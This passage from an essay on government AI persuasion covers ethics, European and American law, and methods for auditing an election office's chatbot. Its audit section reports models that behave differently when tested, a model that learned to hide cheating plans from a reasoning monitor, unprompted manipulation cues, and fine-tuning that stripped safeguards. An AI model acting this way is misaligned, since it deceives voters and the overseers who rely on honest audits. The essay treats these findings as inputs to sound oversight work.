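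A government also has reason to be more careful when it persuades foreigners, because they can't vote it out and have little chance of finding out what it did. Lahmann and colleagues describe self-determination as a people's right to govern itself without outside interference. Governments invoke this right when they complain about Russian trolls, so a defence ministry that secretly shapes another country's debate is doing what its own government objects to.

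Two historical cases of covert persuasion differ in how easily they can be justified. Radio Free Europe's listeners lived under censorship and had a strong interest in hearing other news. The station hid who paid for it but not which side it was on, so its broadcasts are easier to defend than its secrecy about the money. Filipinos, by contrast, were bystanders in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, and they received false claims about a medicine they needed. The philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote a book on lying, warned that lies meant for enemies tend to reach other people as well, but the campaign in the Philippines was aimed at bystanders from the start.

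### The disclosure dilemma

The objections so far favour openness, because people can't consent to persuasion, or decide how far to trust it, if they don't know it is happening. But when British researchers told participants what a chatbot had been instructed to argue, it was half as persuasive. An office that tells people everything they are entitled to know may give up much of the benefit that justified the system.

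Bok's *Lying* (1978) proposes that anyone who thinks a deception is justified should ask whether their reasons would convince a public of reasonable people, including those they plan to deceive. Liars tend to overrate their own reasons, and the test makes them consider the view of the people being deceived. It doesn't require officials to announce each act of concealment, because a community can debate a practice in advance and accept it, as many accept unmarked police cars.

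The labelled prebunk passes easily, and so does the chatbot if its instructions are public. The tailored messages might pass if the government published every version and explained how it decided who received each one. An election office could ask residents in advance whether it may use undisclosed AI personas in local groups, but residents would have good reason to refuse, because they would then have to wonder whether each new neighbour online was an AI persona. The foreign personas fail because the people they deceive cannot take part in the debate.

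It is less clear how to interpret the lost half of the effect. It may never have been legitimate, because people gave the chatbot's arguments extra weight when they mistook it for a neutral source, then corrected for that once they knew better. If so, the office loses nothing it was entitled to. But disclosure may instead make people suspicious of good arguments as well as bad ones. There is some evidence for this too, since telling people that ChatGPT was politically biased made its accurate corrections less persuasive.

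Both are probably true to some extent, but the second doesn't justify hiding the office's purpose. A doctor may know that a frank list of side effects will put some patients off a good drug. She still has to give them the list, but she can explain how rare the side effects are.

The dilemma is also milder than it first appears, because disclosure probably weakens factual debunking much less than it weakens arguments about policy. The largest loss would therefore be in tailored policy messages, where the state has the weakest claim to be persuading anyone. Even if disclosure halved the effect, the office's chatbot campaign might still be affordable. In the most optimistic estimate, the number of people persuaded would fall from 1,500 to 750, and the advertising cost per person persuaded would rise from about $17 to $33.

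These arguments rule out covert personas and secretly tailored policy messages, but not all defensive AI persuasion. Only the worry about scale applies to open, factual persuasion that people can refuse. If an official chatbot patiently answered every doubt citizens had, people might lose the habit of working things out with one another, and the state's mistakes would spread further. That is a reason to use such systems only for a few well-established facts and to leave the rest of public debate to citizens.

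### European law

European human rights law protects false statements as well as true ones. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict speech only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as national security or public health, and is necessary in a democratic society. Lahmann and colleagues explain that a law against disinformation would violate the article if it restricted statements merely because they were untrue. The state has to show a direct and immediate connection between the statement and a threat. The right to free expression also applies "regardless of frontiers", so citizens are generally entitled to read foreign propaganda.

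A state can persuade people without restricting anyone's speech, but Lahmann and colleagues list AI-generated counternarratives among measures that interfere with communication rights, because the state has to decide which content is good or bad. They add that the interference becomes more severe the more a system manages speech automatically. Their view is more convincing for automatic replies to individual posts than for a public notice, which leaves all other statements in place.

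The right to privacy is a greater obstacle to tailored messages. *AI in the age of distrust* (Lahmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLMs could be used to send factual rebuttals to the audiences a hostile campaign had targeted, through the same channels. To find those audiences, a state would have to analyse what people read and write across many platforms. The paper points out that this would involve data on many people with no connection to the campaign, because the system has to learn to distinguish them from people who are connected to it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the state would need a legal basis for processing this data. Collecting less data would offer only limited protection. *AI in Precision Persuasion* (Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts, 2024) reports an experiment for NATO's centre for strategic communications in which even limited data on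 a group were enough to generate powerful messages tailored to it.

The legal scholar Martin Husovec objects to using the precautionary principle against harmful speech because this could give regulators broad political power that should belong to parliaments. Lahmann and colleagues suggest a compromise. Parliament could pass a law that allows AI-assisted intervention in online communication only after a competent authority has declared a serious threat to public security or public health, as described in Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act. At other times, the platforms' legal duties would have to be enough. A rumour about touchscreens would rarely meet this threshold. The threshold seems right for automated intervention, but it would be far too strict for a notice on the election office's website.

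The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A network of fake neighbours that tricked voters into a true belief about voting machines would be deceptive, but the significant harm might be hard to identify. The article mostly addresses outcome harm from manipulation and does not cover much process harm.

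Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An office that met both conditions could therefore legally publish an AI-drafted prebunk without a label. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to disclose intent, although that was the disclosure that made a difference to listeners in the British experiment.

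The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An election office's chatbot would still be covered even if its opponent were a foreign army. The defence ministry's foreign personas would probably be exempt, although they have the weakest moral justification of the four cases. Haiduchyk and colleagues also worry that the Act exempts developers who release open-source systems for free, but those systems must still follow the prohibitions in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50.

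Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising comes closest to the distinction between fact and policy. It covers messages designed and likely to influence a vote or a legislative process, and it requires a label, the sponsor's name and information about any targeting. It excludes official messages strictly limited to how and when to vote, and official public information that isn't meant to influence the result. A European version of the labelled prebunk would normally fall outside the regulation, while the messages against hand counting would probably fall within it. Online advertisers may use personal data to target political messages only if they collected it from the person concerned, with that person's explicit consent to this use. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. These rules would prohibit most of the tailoring in the third case.

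### American law

The United States places fewer limits on what a government may argue for. Under the government speech doctrine, the First Amendment restricts how officials regulate other people's speech but does not require them to be neutral in their own. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) to allow a city to choose which monuments to display in its park. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may criticise views they dislike but may not use the power of their office to punish or suppress them. An election office may therefore tell voters that a rumour is false, but may not threaten a platform to make it delete posts spreading the rumour.

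Other rules apply when public money supports one side of a vote. In *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a public agency could give voters fair information about a ballot measure but could not use public funds to campaign for it unless the law clearly authorised this. Under a similar rule, publicly funded messages against hand counting would probably be unlawful if hand counting were on the ballot, even if the messages were accurate.

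The Smith–Mundt Act of 1948 restricts only the State Department and the agency responsible for international broadcasting, although people often describe it as a general ban on propaganda aimed at Americans. It doesn't bind the Pentagon or a county election office. The Act authorised the State Department to inform foreign audiences, and later amendments kept that material from being distributed at home. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2012, so Americans can now obtain the material, but the two agencies still may not use their funds to influence public opinion in the United States. A separate federal law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

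American law thus gives citizens more protection from their own government's secret persuasion than it gives foreigners. That distinction is hard to maintain online, where a post written for readers in Manila can reach Filipino American voters in California within minutes. Neither these American rules nor Europe's Article 50 clearly requires an election office to tell voters that its chatbot has been instructed to change their minds.

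## How could the persuading system's own alignment be checked?

An election office that intends to persuade openly and factually could still end up with a chatbot that is neither open nor factual. AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the aims people meant it to have, but a persuading system can serve some people's aims and not others'. If an official secretly told the office's chatbot never to mention a broken ballot scanner, and the chatbot obeyed, it would be aligned with the official but not with the purpose the office announced to voters. An auditor should test the system against the announced purpose, because that is what voters agreed to when they opened the chatbot.

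### Six failures and how to look for them

No single check is enough. For example, a fact-checker would pass a chatbot that made only true statements but left out everything that embarrassed the office.

| What could go wrong | Example | Main check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | The chatbot says technicians inspected every machine, but they inspected half | Verify a random sample of its claims | Errors the fact-checker shares, and rare errors about new events |
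| Paltering | It praises the scanners' reliability and never mentions the one that broke | Quiz listeners on awkward truths as well as rumours | Omissions that nobody put in the quiz |
| Political slant | It is patient with Democrats' worries and curt with Republicans' | Send it mirrored prompts and compare the answers | A slant outside party politics, such as favouring officials over critics |
| Drift towards whatever moves people most | After months of adjustments, it starts to frighten voters | Count manipulative cues in every new version | Tricks that aren't on the list of cues |
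| An operator who changes the target | An official adds an order to argue against hand counting | Publish the instructions and log every conversation | An office that publishes one set of instructions and uses another |
| A model with aims nobody chose | It plays down arguments for a ballot measure against data centres, though nobody told it to | Tempt it in tests, and study its reasoning and internal activity | A model that recognises the test |

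Some of these failures can happen without bad intentions. In the British experiments, training models to persuade made them less accurate, so an office that always kept the version that changed the most minds could gradually start spreading more falsehoods.

### Extracting and verifying claims

To check facts, an auditor first needs transcripts. An LLM picks out the statements in each reply that contain factual claims, and a second system or a person then looks for evidence on each claim and rates its accuracy. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, another version of their paper on bunking, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a web-connected model from Perplexity to rate 95,707 statements from three experiments on a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Conversations contained about 35 such statements on average.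 The team then focused on concrete claims that bore on the participant's belief, about 12 per conversation, and counted a claim as false if it scored below 40.

With a truth constraint, 4.0% of the debunking AI's claims were false by this measure. At that rate, 100,000 conversations with 12 claims each would contain about 48,000 false claims.

An auditor can't check all 1.2 million claims in those conversations by hand, so she has to take a sample. Suppose she checks 300 at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all the claims were false, a sample that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, statisticians use a shortcut to estimate this upper limit: they divide three by the number of claims checked.

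| Claims checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below | False claims that could remain among 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 36,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |

If one claim takes ten minutes to check, 300 claims take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours. A fact-checker found no false claims among 128 made by the original DebunkBot, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.3%.

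These figures apply only if the auditor draws each claim independently. Claims from the same conversation often contain the same mistake, so one claim from each of 300 conversations is better evidence than 12 claims from each of 25. Random sampling can also miss the subject that matters most. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's claims concern a scanner that broke this morning, and half of those are false. Voters would have received 6,000 false claims about the scanner, but a random sample of 300 claims would have a 22% chance of containing none of them. An auditor should therefore take a separate sample of claims about events in the past few days.

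Automated checkers miss some false claims and flag some true ones. If 4% of claims were false, and a checker caught 80% of those but also flagged 5% of the true ones, it would flag 8% of all claims, and 60% of its flags would be wrong. A person would have to review the flags and also some of the claims that passed. The checker's record on conspiracy theories is a poor guide to how well it would work for an election office, which also needs it to recognise a real malfunction. Costello and colleagues report that it rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so a checker that rejected every unofficial claim would have agreed with it 91% of the time.

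### Do listeners become more accurate?

Claim-by-claim checks can't expose paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, but an auditor can look for its effects by quizzing listeners on facts the office would rather not discuss. The quiz should include both true and false statements, and each kind should include some that would help the office's reputation and some that would hurt it.

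In an invented example, two chatbots are equally good at reducing belief in the vote-flipping rumour. One is candid and the other is one-sided.

| Share of voters who accept each statement | Before | After the candid chatbot | After the one-sided chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines flipped votes on purpose (false) | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| A scanner broke down on Election Day (true) | 60% | 70% | 45% |
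| Technicians inspected every machine (false) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Voters can check a paper ballot (true) | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| **Average share of correct answers** | **62.5%** | **75%** | **62.5%** |

An office that measured only belief in the rumour would judge both chatbots successful. The full quiz shows that the one-sided chatbot left voters no better informed than before, because it corrected some errors but introduced others.

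People can also learn about the scanner from the news, so the office needs a control group that takes the same quiz. If the office tests the effect of its invitation, it needs about 9,800 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. It would need far fewer if it waited until voters opened the chatbot and then sent a random half to an ordinary information page. If the conversation itself changes beliefs by ten points, about 100 voters in each group are enough.

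A quiz can't show whether the persuasion was honest, because a chatbot could get an excellent score by frightening people into the right answers. The office also shouldn't write the questions alone, since it would be unlikely to ask about an embarrassing fact it hadn't noticed.

### Asking the system to argue the false side

An auditor can also test whether the chatbot would produce persuasion for a manipulation campaign. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation for this purpose. They instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. Another LLM plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. After each of three rounds, an evaluator model labels the persuader's latest message as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate tool detects refusals. The evaluation doesn't score whether the simulated user changes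 its mind, because an argument that fails with one listener may work on another.

The researchers used 600 statements, from harmless facts and conspiracy theories to incitement to murder. They found that a model that refuses to help with an act may still promote it. GPT-4o turned down every request for direct help with 100 extremely harmful acts but tried to persuade the user to commit 59 of them.

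The evaluator agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time. When Kowal and colleagues gave the same conversations to five evaluators, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%. The evaluator could not judge how strong an attempt was, because it did little better than chance on a 100-point scale and kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85. An election office should therefore record only whether its chatbot argued, refused or did neither.

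The office's auditor could check whether the chatbot refuses when told to argue that touchscreens flip votes or that the county has postponed the election. She should put the request in the operator's instructions, which an official might abuse, and in a voter's message, which a prankster might send. She should also ask the chatbot to explain true but awkward events, such as the early miscount in Antrim County. If she tested only for refusals, she could approve a chatbot that refused to discuss both the rumour and the real error, leaving voters' reasonable questions unanswered.

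Retraining a model can remove its refusals. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it refused no more than 3% of requests in any of the most harmful categories. A written rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) told GPT-4o in its system instructions to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. Their detector classed 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, about the same as without the rule. A truth constraint made the conspiracy chatbots more accurate, so such rules can work, but an auditor has to test each one in the finished system.

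### Mirrored prompts

Political slant is easier to see when a tester sends the system two requests separately, differing only in their political side, and compares the replies than when the tester reads a single answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model judged whether both requests got equally helpful answers, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the system refused. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 equally helpful to both sides in 94% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

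OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to equally charged conservative wording. An LLM scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The models stayed close to neutral when the wording was calm and showed more bias when it was charged. OpenAI chose the topics and used its own model as the judge, so a government buyer would want someone else to repeat the test.

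The 2026 vote-flipping rumour was that machines took votes from Democrats, while after 2020 many Republicans believed that machines had taken votes from Trump. To check for partisan bias, an auditor could ask the office's chatbot about both fears in the same words and compare the replies for length, tone and readiness to admit real errors.

The answers to two mirrored prompts shouldn't always match, because the facts may differ. The Antrim error briefly favoured Biden, and a chatbot that invented a similar error in Trump's favour for balance would be spreading a falsehood. Mirrored prompts also can't reveal a bias that affects both sides equally. A chatbot that dismisses every critic of the office, Republican or Democrat, will get a perfect score.

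### Tests for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how often a model uses manipulative methods and, separately, how often it changes people's minds. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to pursue a hidden goal by manipulative means. Others talked to a version with the same kind of goal that was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. An LLM judge then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency.

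At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The lower figure matters more to an office that doesn't intend to manipulate anyone, because it shows that a model given only a goal can manipulate without being told to. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, since cues tend to cluster in the same conversations.

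More manipulation did not reliably lead to more persuasion. In the policy experiments, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of a change in belief whether the chatbot manipulated people. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a test on American voters may be a poor guide to results in another country. The model used more manipulative cues with simulated users than with people, which made simulated users an imperfect substitute.

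A judge can detect only the techniques it was built to find. The detector that Jose and colleagues built looks for six of the 18 propaganda techniques in a standard collection. It works one sentence at a time, so the researchers left out repetition, which can stretch over a whole article. They also dropped "doubt" (attacks on someone's credibility) from their analysis because the detector agreed too little with human experts on it. A campaign against voting machines would rely heavily on doubt. The detector also produces false positives. It flagged 24.5% of the articles that one Mistral model wrote under instructions to avoid propaganda.

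European regulators already expect some testing of this kind. Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. With some exceptions, developers who sign the Code agree to have independent evaluators test their models.

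Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should measure the methods a model uses to manipulate people as well as the harmful outcomes that the Code and the Act focus on, because developers can observe the methods before release, while the harm may appear only afterwards. The Code also applies to the company that develops a model, not to an election office that builds a chatbot with it. A model could pass its developer's tests and then manipulate voters when the office gives it a goal.

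### Estonia's test of Russian propaganda

A government that buys a model to counter a foreign campaign needs to know whether the model already repeats the campaign's claims. In 2026 researchers at the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions about 14 Russian narratives to 60 models in Estonian, English and Russian. The narratives included the claims that Russia was legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones and that NATO had broken a promise not to expand eastwards (Desmarais, 2026, *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda*). Each answer received a score from 1, for repeating false or misleading claims, to 5, for a balanced response.

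The researchers worded the questions in neutral, biased and manipulative ways. Slanted wording nearly doubled the chance of a propaganda-style answer in some cases, according to BNN's *Pētījums* (2026). The best models did about equally well in all three languages. Weaker ones varied by up to 15% between languages, and cheap and open models did noticeably worse in Russian. Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. All four models from the French company Mistral scored below 40%.

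The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models took the top places. A judge may give high marks to answers that resemble its own, even when they contain the same mistakes. The ranking doesn't prove that this happened. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated the judge, and models from Nvidia and Alibaba came next. Outsiders could test for favouritism by scoring the same answers with judges from several companies, as was done for the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation.

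Buyers also need to check a model's propaganda resistance score, not just its overall score. The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, a public leaderboard with open data, covers six benchmarks, only one of which tests propaganda resistance. The overall score averages whichever tests a model has taken, so a model could rank well despite doing poorly on the propaganda test or not taking it.

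A high score doesn't show that a model is neutral, because the benchmark covers falsehoods from only one side. A model that always agreed with the Estonian government might do very well. Some of the narratives also involve real disputes. Historians disagree, for example, about what Western officials told Soviet leaders about NATO in 1990, and a judge that treated the question as settled could mark down a careful answer. A defender should add questions about falsehoods that favor its own side.

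The models in the Estonian test could not search the web, but many chatbots can, and the sources they find may be worse than their training data. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a study in which NATO's centre for strategic communications examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Four AI applications cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. An auditor who asked only in Latvian would have missed most of these citations, though a citation doesn't prove that the answer repeated the source's claims.

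Asking in several languages can also miss errors, because a chatbot can be consistently wrong. In an audit for Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. The Russian answer was correct and the Romanian answer wrong in two of the audit's three rounds.

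Small audits can also mislead. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work had suggested. They attribute the difference mainly to the earlier work having put only a few questions to a few models. The test by NPR and NewsGuard that Huo describes used 30 questions. If a chatbot passes three quarters of 30 questions, its true success rate could be from about 60% to 90%.

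### Instructions, logs and outside audits

Tests before launch can't reveal what an operator does later. If the office publishes the chatbot's instructions, voters and journalists can see that they include correcting a rumour but don't include arguing against hand counting. The office could also publish a hash of the instructions, a short code that a program calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor with access to the running system could then check whether the instructions in use produce the same hash.

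Even genuine instructions reveal only part of a chatbot's behaviour. Wardle and colleagues point out that researchers typically write a short prompt, and the model then generates its replies through processes nobody can see. In an inoculation game, by contrast, a fixed decision tree determines every reply. The office's chatbot might also change if its supplier updates the model or somebody edits the official pages it searches. An auditor needs a dated record of the model's version, the pages and the instructions, and should repeat the main tests after every change.

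Auditors can use logs to see what the chatbot told real voters. But the logs also give the state a record of people's political doubts, and Wardle and colleagues warn of privacy risks in large collections of transcripts. The office could remove names, let auditors read the logs only on its premises, and delete them after a set period. This would protect voters but limit what a later investigation could discover. Because the office keeps the logs, auditors should also pose as ordinary voters and check that their own conversations are recorded unaltered.

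### When the checks themselves fail

An automated fact-checker may share the persuader's errors, because both learned from the same text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that material from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. If both models have learned the same false story, the checker will approve it. Suppose 4% of the persuader's claims are false and the checker shares half of those mistakes. Even if it catches all the others, it will report an error rate of 2%, however many claims it checks. An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing claims with evidence that no model produced, such as maintenance records and paper ballots.

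Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) showed models a mix of test and real conversations and asked which were which. The best model did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model with a hidden aim could therefore behave well during the audit and mislead only real voters. Nobody has shown an election chatbot doing this. An auditor can make it harder by replaying real voters' questions and comparing test results with logs of ordinary use.

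Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might find a plan to frighten a voter in that reasoning. But this evidence can disappear if training penalises it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave out the plan and often kept cheating. Google described the same problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). If an office penalised its chatbot for writing "this voter is anxious, so stress the danger", the chatbot might still exploit anxiety but stop writing about it. The office should use the reasoning to investigate problems, not to train the chatbot.

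Researchers are also trying to read a model's aims from the activity inside its network. Tools that do this are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). A clean result from such a tool therefore shouldn't outweigh signs of a problem in the transcripts. An office that rents a model over the internet usually can't examine its internal activity and has to rely on the developer.

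### Who may audit a state's system, and who can switch it off?

An audit can fail because it serves the wrong people. In its own audit after the American campaign against Chinese vaccines, the Pentagon criticised its contractor for hiding the accounts' origin badly. That criticism was reasonable for a military that wanted better concealment, but it did nothing for the Filipinos who had read the falsehoods.

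An election office also shouldn't choose its only auditor or be able to keep the audit report secret. Many American election offices already test their voting machines publicly before an election, with party observers present. The chatbot could be tested the same way, with observers from each party submitting questions and watching the scoring. A state auditor who answers to the legislature could have access to the instructions and logs, and outside researchers could question the public version without asking permission. This arrangement would not work for a defence ministry's covert personas abroad, because the people they target can't appoint an auditor and any outside test would require revealing that the personas exist.

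Several parties may be able to stop the system, but each option has a drawback. The office can turn off its chatbot, though it may hesitate if that means admitting a mistake just before a vote. A court can order a shutdown but may take days. The company that supplies the model can withdraw it within minutes, but this gives a private firm power over a public service. The office can avoid this dependence by running an open model on its own computers. But BNN reports that Krister Kruusma of the Institute of the Estonian Language said open models, the only option for many institutions, don't yet meet Estonia's needs.

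Delay in stopping a faulty chatbot matters because it repeats its mistakes. Suppose it holds 2,000 conversations an hour and wrongly tells one voter in ten that a polling station has closed. If an official stops it after ten minutes, about 33 people will have heard the error. If the decision has to wait 12 hours for a committee to meet, 2,400 people will have heard it.

The safest arrangement would let any one of several people stop the chatbot immediately, including an official outside the election office, but require them to agree before it restarts. A hostile campaign might then try to provoke a shutdown on election day by flooding the office with false complaints. The office can limit the damage by blocking only the affected topic where possible and by preparing an ordinary web page to replace the chatbot. If the chatbot has given voters wrong information and the office can't contact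 them directly, it will also have to publish a correction where they are likely to see it.
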